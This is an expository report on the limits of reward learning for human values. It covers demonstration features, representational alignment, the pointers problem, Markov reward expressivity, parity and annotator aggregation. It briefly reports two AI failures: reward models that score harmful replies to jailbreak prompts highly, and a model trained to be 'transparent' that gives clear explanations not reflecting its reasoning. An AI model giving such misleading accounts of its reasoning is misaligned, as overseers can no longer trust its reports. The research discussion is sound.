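A robot may have the right feature and still learn nothing useful about it. Someone showing an arm how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and let its distance from the laptop vary, although they would be upset if it spilled there. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, call such a feature underspecified. Their model gives each feature its own $\beta$:

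$$P(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

The weights here are on reward, so there is no minus sign. For each feature, the demonstrations depend only on the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$. Someone who is indifferent to the laptop has $\theta_i = 0$, and someone who cares but is not paying attention has $\beta_i = 0$. The product is 0 in both cases, so the two people behave the same way, and we cannot tell which of them is holding the arm by collecting more demonstrations.

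The demonstrations can at least show which features the person was not controlling. If the cup stays nearly upright in all ten demonstrations but its distance from the laptop varies widely, the person was probably controlling the angle and not the distance. How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who did or did not pursue each one and recorded the variance in samples of ten. The robot compares the real variance with these records to find the best-fitting set of neglected features. A language model first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, such as the distance from a fork. This avoids pointless questions, but it could also remove an unusual feature that the person does care about.

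The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for demonstrations that take it into account. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations given after such an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Demonstrations given without guidance lowered it by 0.018.

The explanation may have helped less than these figures suggest. It allowed the learning algorithm to assume that people were attending to the named feature, and to use the new demonstrations mainly to estimate that feature's weight. Without this adjustment, the explained demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the adjustment to every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant.

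In a follow-up, the same team replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which ask less of people who have already struggled to demonstrate what they want. The method in Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Asking Smarter Questions*, keeps what the demonstrations taught about the well-controlled features. It treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant features are close to zero. The robot then shows people the pair of paths whose comparison should tell it most about the weights $w$:

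$$\text{information gained} = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_q\,[H(w \mid q)]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $q$ is the person's answer. If only the weight on the laptop feature is uncertain, the two options in the best pairs differ in their distance from the laptop. The standard method instead starts from the weights the demonstrations suggested, including misleading weights for neglected features, and uses its first few questions to correct the misleading ones.

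In simulations with one or two neglected features, the new method did 13.0% better than the standard one after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, resetting the uncertain weights and telling people which feature to consider each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it more. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study tested the questions but not whether the robot could detect those features itself. In the simulations, wrongly flagging a well-taught feature discarded useful information, and the robot needed more questions to recover it.

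Telling people what to consider also has a drawback, because someone who attends only to the laptop can reveal that they prefer more distance from it, but not how much smoothness they would give up to get it. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about that tradeoff. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature. Similarly, annotators who judge replies only on discretion would show that they prefer it, but not how they weigh it against helpfulness.

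These two kinds of robot failure are probably the clearest example of the difference between a representational limit and a data gap:

| | No feature for the concern | Feature present, weight open |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in the demonstrations | The person looks random under every setting of the weights | The feature varies widely |
| Effect of more demonstrations | None | Useful only if the person attends to the feature |
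| Suitable response | Learn less from the input, then add a feature | Ask about the feature by name |
| What else could look the same | Careless or undecided people, or a wrong model of how they choose | Real indifference |

An investigator should check whether any setting of the weights explains the demonstrations before asking which weights are uncertain. For example, someone steering a cup around their own body is not controlling its distance from the laptop, so that distance may vary widely and the second method could flag it. The robot would then ask questions about the laptop and learn nothing about the person's clothes.

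### When the system learned its own features

A language model learns its features during training, so investigators have no list to check for a missing one. They can still test whether the model treats as similar the things that people find similar. Researchers call this agreement representational alignment. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether it helps a system learn values.

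How a system measures similarity between actions can affect how well it predicts their value. Suppose a system's only feedback is on stealing candy, which a person scored 30 points below neutral. If the system gives stealing a bicycle a similarity of 0.8 to stealing candy, a basic learner predicts a score 24 points below neutral. If the similarity is 0.1, the learner predicts a score only 3 points below neutral, and may have to steal a bicycle and receive feedback to correct that prediction.

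Wynn and colleagues used an existing dataset of moral judgements to write 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People in the United States scored how moral each action was and judged how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers then obtained similarities for the same pairs from 16 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from four GPT models. They measured each model's representational alignment by how closely its ranking of the pairs by similarity matched people's.

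Next, a simple learner used each model's similarities, which it could not change, to predict moral scores. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions from a set of 25 and received that action's score with a little noise added. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback. In both stages, the learner earned higher average scores and chose fewer actions that people had rated below 50 when the model's similarities were more human-like. Similarities between familiar and new actions mattered more than similarities among the familiar ones, as the researchers had predicted mathematically.

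The result held for most of the other human judgements Wynn and colleagues tried, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where representational alignment had no significant effect on choices among new actions. As a control, they also rewarded the learner for choosing actions with longer descriptions. Human similarities were not the best basis for that task, so they do not help with everything.

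A better-aligned model might also be better in some other way, such as having more training data. The researchers partly addressed this by gradually blending each model's similarities with people's, and every model did better as the blend became more human. That is good evidence that the similarities themselves matter. But people may judge two actions similar partly because both are wrong, in which case human similarities already contain some of the answer. In the paper's first experiment, which was simulated, the similarities contained all of it, because the researchers calculated the perfect similarities from the moral scores.

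Even so, poor representational alignment does not prove a representational limit, which would require two actions that the system represents identically but people score differently. A learner that can tell all the actions apart can in principle memorise the score of each one it tries. Poor alignment makes it worse at predicting the scores of actions it has not tried, which is serious if trying them does harm.

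A later version of the paper added nine chat models, including GPT-4o. These models read the earlier actions and rewards and then chose directly. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, which left little for representational alignment to explain, and its correlation with the average score was only 0.1. For recent models, a general similarity score is probably too coarse. A model could agree with people about the similarity of thousands of pairs of actions and still treat telling Alex's doctor and telling a colleague as the same action. A better test would compare pairs that differ only in the value under investigation.

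### When the value concerns something outside the system's model

Comparing similarities assumes that people and the system have the same things to compare. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that they may not. The argument goes as follows:

1. People value things such as trees, friends and the happiness of strangers. They infer these things from what they see and hear, so the things belong to their model of the world. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables.
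2. People care about the actual state of these things, beyond their own beliefs about it. Someone who hopes that a missing friend is happy does not merely want to think so.
3. They often cannot find out the actual state, even in principle. Their choices and rankings therefore reflect only their estimates.
4. To serve the values themselves, a system needs to know what each inferred thing corresponds to in the world or in its own model.
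5. There may be nothing for it to correspond to. A person can value the happiness of ghosts.

Wentworth's main example is an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little attention, and none of the pictures show it. The person ranks this world about as highly as one with no genocide. When another world's pictures include news reports of mass graves, the person ranks it low. The system may infer that people want genocides kept out of the news.

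The person ranks worlds by their expected value given the pictures, $\mathbb{E}[u(X) \mid \text{pictures}]$, not by their actual value $u(X)$. Suppose a genocide lowers a world's value by 100, and the person thinks a world with ordinary pictures has a 1% chance of containing a hidden one. Every world with ordinary pictures then loses 1 point, whether or not it contains a genocide. If pictures of graves raise the chance to 95%, a world with those pictures loses 95 points. A system can fit these judgements perfectly by learning to avoid certain pictures.

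Asking people instead to rank the system's possible actions would help only if they could predict each action's consequences. They may lack the time or knowledge, and some actions may not fit their model of the world. Wentworth's example is explaining genetic engineering to a premodern thinker.

Wentworth attributes the genocide and ghost examples to the same cause, but a diagnosis should separate them. In the first, the system may represent the genocide well. The feedback failed, as it does when annotators overlook a leak, and showing people better evidence would help. Better evidence would not help in the ghost example, because nothing real matches the idea of a ghost. A system that uses the believer's model of the world will make bad predictions, but in a more accurate model "the happiness of ghosts" may have no meaning.

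A review posted with the essay compares this to what de Blanc called an ontological crisis, in which an agent changes its model of the world and must work out what its old goals now refer to. The reviewer suggests defining values in a rough model and requiring every more detailed model to include a mapping back to the rough one. A person who values forests could then keep that value after learning that trees are made of cells. This seems a sensible description of a solution, but it leaves open how to find the mapping for a particular person and system.

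The most natural reply to Wentworth is that capable systems will share many human concepts, and the essay accepts part of this. Trees occur all over the Earth, and examining one helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern. Concepts such as loyalty are harder to find in the physical world, but they help predict what people write, which is what language models learn to do. Recent models also do well at listing what matters morally in a written case, and researchers have found internal features for some moral concepts. When a large language model fails to learn a familiar value, a completely missing concept therefore now seems one of the less likely explanations. The reply is less reassuring for a robot that learns from camera images or a small reward model with a narrow set of inputs.

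A model may also pass a test of a concept without understanding it as people do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that researchers often give models the same exams as people, which are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. A person who can define a breach of confidence and recognise a few examples almost certainly has the concept, because few human misunderstandings would survive both tests, but a model might pass both and still misunderstand it. An investigator should therefore include cases that would be pointless in an exam for people, such as the same disclosure written as a poem, a spreadsheet entry and a line of code.

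## Values that a single reward number cannot express

A model can still fail if its objective has the wrong mathematical form, even when it can tell a betrayal from a permitted disclosure in any format and has all the data it could use from one person with settled values. The usual form is a single reward number. The computer scientist Richard Sutton defended this form with the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of that number over time.

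Most proofs about the hypothesis concern a Markov reward, which depends on the agent's current state and action but not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and its value is

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2)+\dots\right].$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

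### A task that no Markov reward captures

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. One has only two states and two actions. We can picture it as a robot that alternates between a kitchen and a bedroom, and in each room either plays music or stays silent. Its owner wants music in exactly one of the rooms and doesn't mind which.

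Let $K$ be the reward for what the robot does in the kitchen and $B$ the reward for what it does in the bedroom. If it starts in the kitchen and $\gamma$ is 0.9, its policy has a value of $5.26K + 4.74B$. Writing the kitchen action first, the values of the four possible policies must satisfy

$$V(\text{music, silence}) + V(\text{silence, music}) = V(\text{music, music}) + V(\text{silence, silence}),$$

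because each side counts the same four rewards once. The owner likes the two policies on the left. If both have the highest possible value, the two on the right must have it too, so the robot has no reason to avoid them. A looser requirement, that each good policy should merely score higher than each bad one, also fails, since the left side would then be larger than the right.

It would be easy to reward music in the kitchen and silence in the bedroom, but the reward cannot express the owner's indifference between that arrangement and its opposite. Abel and colleagues give a similar example of an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever it is. You cannot tell from the agent's position which way it has been going.

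"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also tests randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, to see whether a reward can express each set. In nearly every setting tested, no reward could express some of the sets, so the failures are not limited to a few contrived puzzles. But people do not choose their values at random, so the experiment gives little idea of how often a reward would fail to express a human value.

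### Which requirement the preference breaks

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, replied by working out exactly what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

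1. Completeness: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, at the same odds, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal $\gamma$-indifference: putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which cannot be negative.

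The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern for representing preferences by expected utility. The fifth is new, and in terms of utility $u$ it requires

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

The robot's owner violates the fifth condition. Let A be silence in the bedroom and B be music there. The owner prefers A after music in the kitchen and B after silence in the kitchen, so $u(A)-u(B)$ would have to be positive in the first case and negative in the second.

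The problem goes away if the state also records what the robot did in the last room. A reward of 1 for doing something different this time then favours both of the owner's arrangements over constant music or constant silence. More generally, Bowling and colleagues point out that any preferences meeting the first four conditions can be expressed by a reward that depends on the whole history, since each step can earn the change in utility it brings. However, an agent or a human overseer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

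The Markov restriction is usually less serious for a language model than it sounds, because a reward model that reads an entire conversation before scoring it already has the history in its input. The restriction matters when developers score messages separately, as in the example of the retailer whose harmless-looking searches add up to a leak, or when the relevant event happened in an earlier conversation that is not in the input.

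Abel and colleagues also describe two policies that differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Alex might want a friend who would keep the secret if asked, even if nobody ever asks. If nobody asks, a loyal friend and a disloyal one behave identically, so no reward based on what happens can favour the loyal one. Bowling and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that policies with the same histories are equally good, which is sensible for most engineering but leaves Alex's preference unexpressed.

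### Caps, risk and lost options

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three kinds of task that people might want to set. They required a reward to rank all policies correctly. They chose this standard because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find. A weaker standard requires only that the right policy be optimal, and a Markov reward can meet it for any single policy that uses no randomness and ignores history.

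The first kind of task has several aims. Skalse and Abate proved that if any Markov reward ranks the policies correctly, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. To see what this excludes, suppose Alex wants the most helpful assistant whose leak rate is at most 5%:

| Assistant | Leak rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 2 |
| B | 8% | 3 |
| C | 0% | 1 |
| A half the time, C half the time | 2% | 1.5 |
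| B half the time, C half the time | 4% | 2 |

Alex prefers A to B because B exceeds the cap on the leak rate. When each is mixed with C, both mixtures are under the cap, so Alex prefers the one containing B. No weighted sum can agree with both judgements, because C adds the same amount to each mixture. This reversal violates independence. A longer memory would not help, because a leak rate is an average over all the conversations that might occur, and no single history contains it. A single reward number also cannot express rules that give one aim strict priority, or that judge a policy by its worst-served aim, except in trivial cases.

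It is debatable whether this is a problem with rewards or with caps. If every leak does the same harm, Alex might, on reflection, replace the cap with a fixed penalty per leak, which a reward can express easily. The cap is harder to dismiss when it comes from a law or a promise.

The second kind of task involves caution about risk. Many people would take a certain reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually explain this by saying that people maximise something like the square root of the total, which gives the certain option a score of 2.24 and the gamble only 1.66. Separate Markov rewards cannot add up to this square root, because the amount each point adds depends on how many points the agent already has, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that. The first point adds 1 to the square root, while the tenth adds only 0.16.

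Skalse and Abate proved that if a new reward ranks every conceivable history in the same order as the old one, its total can only be the old total multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Neither change makes an agent more cautious. The proof assumes that $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, which it almost always is in practice. It also requires the rankings to match on histories that a particular environment may rule out. For example, if an agent receives all its reward in one final step, a developer can make it more cautious by giving it the square root of that reward instead. Adding the running total to the state would allow the same change in longer tasks, and Bowling and colleagues recommend a richer state for a similar example.

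Skalse and Abate call the third kind of task modal because it concerns what could happen as well as what does. In their example, an agent is instructed to always be able to return to its starting point. The agent does not have to go back, so a reward for going back would not capture the instruction. Similarly, Alex may want an assistant never to leave the diagnosis where a stranger could read it, even if no stranger ever does.

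An ordinary reward can match a modal task in a single known environment. For example, a developer could list every folder in Alex's office that strangers can open and penalise saving the diagnosis in any of them. But the list would be wrong in the next office, and Skalse and Abate proved that no single reward works in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Including each folder's access permissions in the state would help, but some part of the system would then have to determine those permissions.

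### Using several rewards

Since one number is often too few, it is natural to try several. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, did this by giving an agent more than one reward and setting a minimum for each. In the music example, let the first reward be 1 whenever the robot plays music and the second be −1. The minimum is 2 for the first total and −8 for the second, so acceptable policies must have a discounted total of music between 2 and 8:

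| Where the robot plays music | Discounted total of music | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 0 | No |
| Bedroom only | 4.74 | Yes |
| Kitchen only | 5.26 | Yes |
| Both rooms | 10 | No |

Miura proved that multiple rewards can always separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones if the policies have no randomness and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. It may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies, which in a realistic environment is far too many to write down. The proof also doesn't give an algorithm for finding them.

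The problem returns if the robot can act randomly. A robot that tosses a coin in every room has a discounted total of 5, so it passes both tests. Yet half the time it makes the same choice in two successive rooms, which the owner wanted to prevent. Its average behaviour equals the average of the two good policies, and Miura's result implies that no number of rewards with minimums can accept both good policies and exclude the random one. Recording the robot's last action in the state is a better solution here than adding rewards.

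### Valuing something for its own sake

A list of numbers can rank everything a person cares about and still omit why they care. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who values a flu vaccination because it makes her less likely to get flu. A utility function can assign a number to being vaccinated and another to being free of flu, but it cannot record that she values one because of the other. De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome $o$ as

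$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the expected value that $o$ adds by changing the chance of another outcome $x_i$. If flu is worth −10 to Miriam and the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%, vaccination is worth 1.5 to her, although she gives it no value for its own sake. Sam is already immune but regards vaccination as a civic duty worth 1.5. They make the same choice until they learn that this year's vaccine does not work. Its value to Miriam then falls to zero, while Sam, who values the act itself, may still go.

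Someone who keeps Alex's eating disorder secret for Alex's sake would tell a paramedic about it if Alex collapsed. A system that had learned only that secrecy is good might not. De Font-Reaulx warns that inverse reinforcement learning is prone to this mistake, because an algorithm that sees Miriam get vaccinated may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself.

However, this limit is weaker than the previous ones. A system can place a reward on not having flu and use a separate model of the world to work out what vaccination is worth. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. A system loses the information when it stores only the final valuations.

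### Hard choices

Completeness looks like the most innocent of the five conditions, but many philosophers reject it. Ruth Chang, who has written about hard choices since the 1990s, gives a simple argument against it in *Hard Choices* (2017). Imagine someone tasting a lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie:

1. Neither tastes better to them than the other.
2. The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
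3. The pie with cream still does not taste better than the sorbet.

If one number measured tastiness, the first judgement would mean that the pie and the sorbet had the same number. The second would mean that the pie with cream had a higher number than the plain pie, and therefore a higher number than the sorbet, which contradicts the third judgement. Chang calls this the Small Improvement Argument. The example is about taste because people are rarely wrong about what tastes better to them at that moment, so it is hard to blame the result on ignorance.

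Chang distinguishes three ideas that writers on AI often conflate. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures them. They may still be easy to compare. For example, a lifetime's achievement contributes more to a good life than a slice of pie. Two things are incomparable if no positive relation of value holds between them. They are on a par if they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

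Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, defends parity as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, so the two are comparable. If the sculptor improved in small steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, it seems implausible that any one step could make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is vague, and that arguments by small steps are unreliable with vague terms. By the same reasoning, a heap of sand would remain a heap however many grains were removed one at a time.

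Other philosophers deny that value is incomplete. Some hold that one of any two options is always better or the two are equal, even when we can't tell which. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) argues that plausible principles together rule out incomparability in how good lives are for the people who live them. An investigator does not have to settle this, because no single number can reproduce Chang's three judgements if the person who supplies the data makes them.

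Replacing the number with a range does not help much. The philosopher Joshua Gert suggested calling one item better than another only if its whole range is higher. This works for the desserts if the sorbet's range is 3 to 7, the pie's is 4 to 5 and the pie with cream's is 5.5 to 6. But if a sprig of mint improves the sorbet slightly, its new range must lie entirely above 7. The sorbet then beats both versions of the pie, though such a small improvement should not settle the comparison. Chang (2005) argues in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that no reasonable rule for comparing ranges leaves room for parity.

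*On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) proposes replacing the single reward number with a list of numbers, one for each dimension of a value such as creativity. The list keeps more information, but it cannot identify hard choices without a rule about which trade-offs are acceptable. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are each better in some respect, yet the choice between them is not hard.

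Wang's suggestion builds on work by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think a choice is hard when more than one way of ranking the options is permissible. An AI agent could contain several reward functions with slightly different weights, and prefer an option only when they all agree. Here is a version with two reward functions and invented scores for a holiday:

| Option | Low cost | Architecture | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
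|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 6 | 4 | 5.20 | 4.80 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper | 6.3 | 4 | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Barcelona | 4 | 6 | 4.80 | 5.20 |

Both reward functions prefer the cheaper trip to Lisbon over the original one, but they disagree about whether Barcelona is better than Lisbon, both before and after the price cut. The pair therefore reproduces all three judgements in the dessert example. Wang has not built such a system, and someone would still have to decide which weights are permissible.

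### Could any formal object represent human values?

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes the strongest claim in this area, that "no consistent formal object can represent human values completely". It bases this on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function puts all outcomes in one order, and Berlin denies that such an order exists. Spizzirri is right that, if Berlin's view is correct, no utility function can represent human values completely.

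But the conclusion is about every consistent formal object, including a set of reward functions, which does not put all outcomes in one order. Spizzirri concedes much of this, accepting that a system can represent several incommensurable aims by keeping every option that no other option beats on all of them. Spizzirri replies that the system must eventually act. It then has to weigh the aims after all, pick arbitrarily, or ask a person each time, which would not be practical at scale.

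Still, picking arbitrarily is sometimes acceptable. People facing hard choices also have to act, and if Lisbon and Barcelona are on a par, an assistant that books either has done nothing wrong. Wang contrasts this with the choice a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's faced between joining the Free French and caring for his mother, where tossing a coin seems inappropriate. A series of arbitrary picks can also leave a system with something worse than it started with, as when it swaps the pie with cream for the sorbet, and then the sorbet for the plain pie. To avoid that, it has to keep track of what it gave up, which is another reason to include history in the state.

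Spizzirri combines Berlin's view with two other problems. Data about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose, and a fixed description of values will stop fitting as AI changes the world. For example, a model trained to be "transparent" might learn to give clear explanations that do not reflect its actual reasoning, a distinction its developers had not considered. Both problems are serious, but they concern the evidence for a specification and the decision to stop revising it, not its mathematical form. In this report's terms, the transparency example looks more like a data gap or a missing feature. Spizzirri argues that the known solutions to the three problems undermine each other, but accepts that this does not prove that every fixed specification must fail.

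The theorems about rewards show only that, for a given description of the state, no Markov reward reproduces certain rankings or sets of policies. A learning system may still be able to act on the corresponding values. According to Skalse and Abate, specialised algorithms already exist for some tasks with caps or strict priorities, some tasks that involve risk, and some modal tasks. They leave open how much harm it does to approximate such a task with an ordinary reward, though the harm may be small in many cases.

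Another gap between the theorems and language models is that a reward model usually scores replies, not the outcomes they describe. With one number per reply, it can still give the highest score to a reply that says two options are hard to compare and leaves the decision to Alex. Wang claims that all current AI agents fail to identify hard choices, but grants that the main argument for this may not apply directly to language models, which generate text about options instead of optimising over them. Wang still doubts that behaviour alone can clearly distinguish a hard choice from indifference or uncertainty. A language model could therefore succeed at identifying hard choices, but its success would be difficult to verify.

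### How to recognise a form limit

The most direct test is to write down a few judgements that the system keeps getting wrong, and every fact they depend on, then check whether any numbers of the required form satisfy them all. This takes only a few lines of algebra for the music example and the leak cap. For larger problems with a known, finite environment, Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm. It calculates how often each acceptable policy takes each action in each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then searches for the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the largest margin. If the best margin is zero, no reward works and the investigator can stop collecting data. If the algorithm finds a reward that works, something other than the form of the objective is preventing the system from learning the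 value.

When a reward model's form cannot express a person's values, it makes errors in predicting their comparisons that more data does not remove. Suppose someone picks a pie with cream over a plain pie 95% of the time, but splits evenly between a sorbet and either pie. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley-Terry model scores the sorbet halfway between the two pies. It therefore predicts that the person will choose the cream pie over the plain one only 79% of the time, and that they will choose the cream pie over the sorbet, and the sorbet over the plain pie, 66% of the time instead of 50%. A person whose taste for something sharp varies from day to day would produce the same pattern of choices, so the investigator should also ask whether the person has a preference at all, and repeat the questions on the same day.

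Changing one thing at a time helps to identify which form is needed:

| What the investigator changes | Sign of a form limit | What the objective may need |
|---|---|---|
| What happened earlier, with the present options fixed | The preference reverses | History in the state |
| Two policies, by mixing each with the same third policy | The preference reverses | A separate cap or constraint |
| What could have happened, with the actual events fixed | The judgement changes | Information about what is possible |
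| One option, by improving it slightly | The person still prefers neither | Several permissible rankings |
| Whether the outcome still serves its purpose | Its value disappears | A reward on the purpose and a model of its causes |

A form limit is a fairly unlikely explanation for the leak of Alex's diagnosis if the reward model reads the whole conversation and can combine facts such as the recipient and Alex's consent. The preference for discretion in that conversation is complete, and a single score per reply can express it. A form limit is more plausible if developers score messages separately or have set a limit on the overall leak rate. All the judgements in these tests should come from one person, because answers pooled from several people can form a cycle even when no individual's preferences do.

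## Pooling many people's preferences into one reward

Reward models usually learn from many annotators, whose combined preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose three annotators compare three replies to the colleague who asks about Alex. One reply deflects the question, one hints that Alex is unwell, and one tells everything.

| Annotator | Ranking | Reason |
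|---|---|---|
| Dana | deflect, hint, tell | The less said, the better |
| Eli | hint, tell, deflect | The colleague should know something, but preferably not the details |
| Farah | tell, deflect, hint | Hints start rumours, so say everything or nothing |

Two of the three prefer deflecting to hinting, two prefer hinting to telling, and two prefer telling to deflecting. This is called a Condorcet cycle. No single reward can match all three majority preferences, because deflecting would have to score higher than itself.

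The Bradley-Terry model turns a two-thirds majority into a reward difference of $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Reward differences around any loop of replies must add up to zero, but the three differences here would add up to 2.08. Xing (2026) proved in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a reward can fit all the comparisons exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a Condorcet cycle becomes almost certain as the number of replies grows. The proof assumes at least three annotators with random rankings, where every possible ranking has some chance of occurring. The result is less serious in practice because nearly all real annotators put gibberish last, and one cycle among thousands of replies does little harm.

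The cycles that Xing found in real votes were small. The data, from Chatbot Arena, as LMArena was then called, included 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Any reward would leave at least 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Voting noise alone would produce about 2.5% on average, and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty. After correcting for noise, the best reward lost about 0.0009 nats per comparison, roughly a sixtieth of the best reward's loss on the three replies about Alex. But these votes compare whole chatbots across many prompts. Averaging over prompts could hide larger cycles among replies to a single prompt, or create cycles that no single prompt contains.

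### How a majority can submerge a minority's value

Pooling can distort a value even when the preferences form no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention the Pell Grant, which is US aid for students from low-income families.

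Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and find information about the grant a minor nuisance, with a value of −1. To the other 20% it has a value of 10. The average value of mentioning the grant is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so the chatbot should mention it. But 80% of users choose the reply that leaves it out, and a Bradley-Terry model gives the grant information a reward of $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. The comparisons record how many people want the information but not how much they want it. Even if the high-income users chose probabilistically, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, only 42% of choices would favour mentioning the grant, and the reward would still be negative.

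A reward model could learn to reward leaking Alex's diagnosis in the same way, if a fifth of annotators cared intensely about secrets and the rest found discretion slightly irritating. An investigator might mistake this for a gap in the data or a lack of settled values among annotators, even though the data contain plenty of relevant pairs and every annotator has a firm preference.

With more than two replies, the learned ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of beating a reply drawn at random from the set, with a draw against itself counting as half a win. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by this count if every pair appears equally often, the data are unlimited and the model can give each reply any score. They illustrate how this can go wrong with three options:

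| Reply | Value to annotators | Average value | Share preferring it | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 to 60% of them, 0 to the rest | 6 | 60% over B, 60% over C | 0.57 |
| B | 3 to 90% of them, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 40% over A, 90% over C | 0.60 |
| C | 2 to all of them | 2 | 40% over A, 10% over B | 0.33 |

Reply A has the highest average value and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the reward model ranks B first. If the developer removed C from the data, A would come first. Whether a reward model ranks discretion above a leak can therefore depend on which other replies annotators saw. Checking only for majority cycles would miss this problem, because there is no such cycle here even though the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.20, slightly more than in Alex's case.

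Xing gives an example with almost the same percentages but a different cause. All the annotators agree that A is best and C is worst, but they pay much closer attention when comparing B with C. The reward model again ranks B first. An investigator can't tell from the comparisons alone whether the annotators disagree or are in a hurry, but might find out by giving some of them more time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied how hidden context affects a language model's reward, using Anthropic's preference data, in which some labels mark the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and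 25.1% for one trained on both.

They also built a detector for mixed objectives. It gives each reply a range of possible values instead of one number, and calculates $r^2$, the share of the total variation that comes from differences between replies rather than from the ranges. In one version, $r^2$ was 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate datasets and 0.53 for the mixture. In another version, the corresponding values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A score of 0.53 came from mixed objectives in the first version and from a single objective in the second, so an investigator needs a comparison dataset to interpret it.

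The researchers had to create some of this hidden context themselves. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which objective applied, and the reward models learned to use that clue. They removed the clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite objective. An investigator should check whether the prompt already reveals the context before blaming hidden context for a failure.

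### Separating what the features erase from what no reward can reconcile

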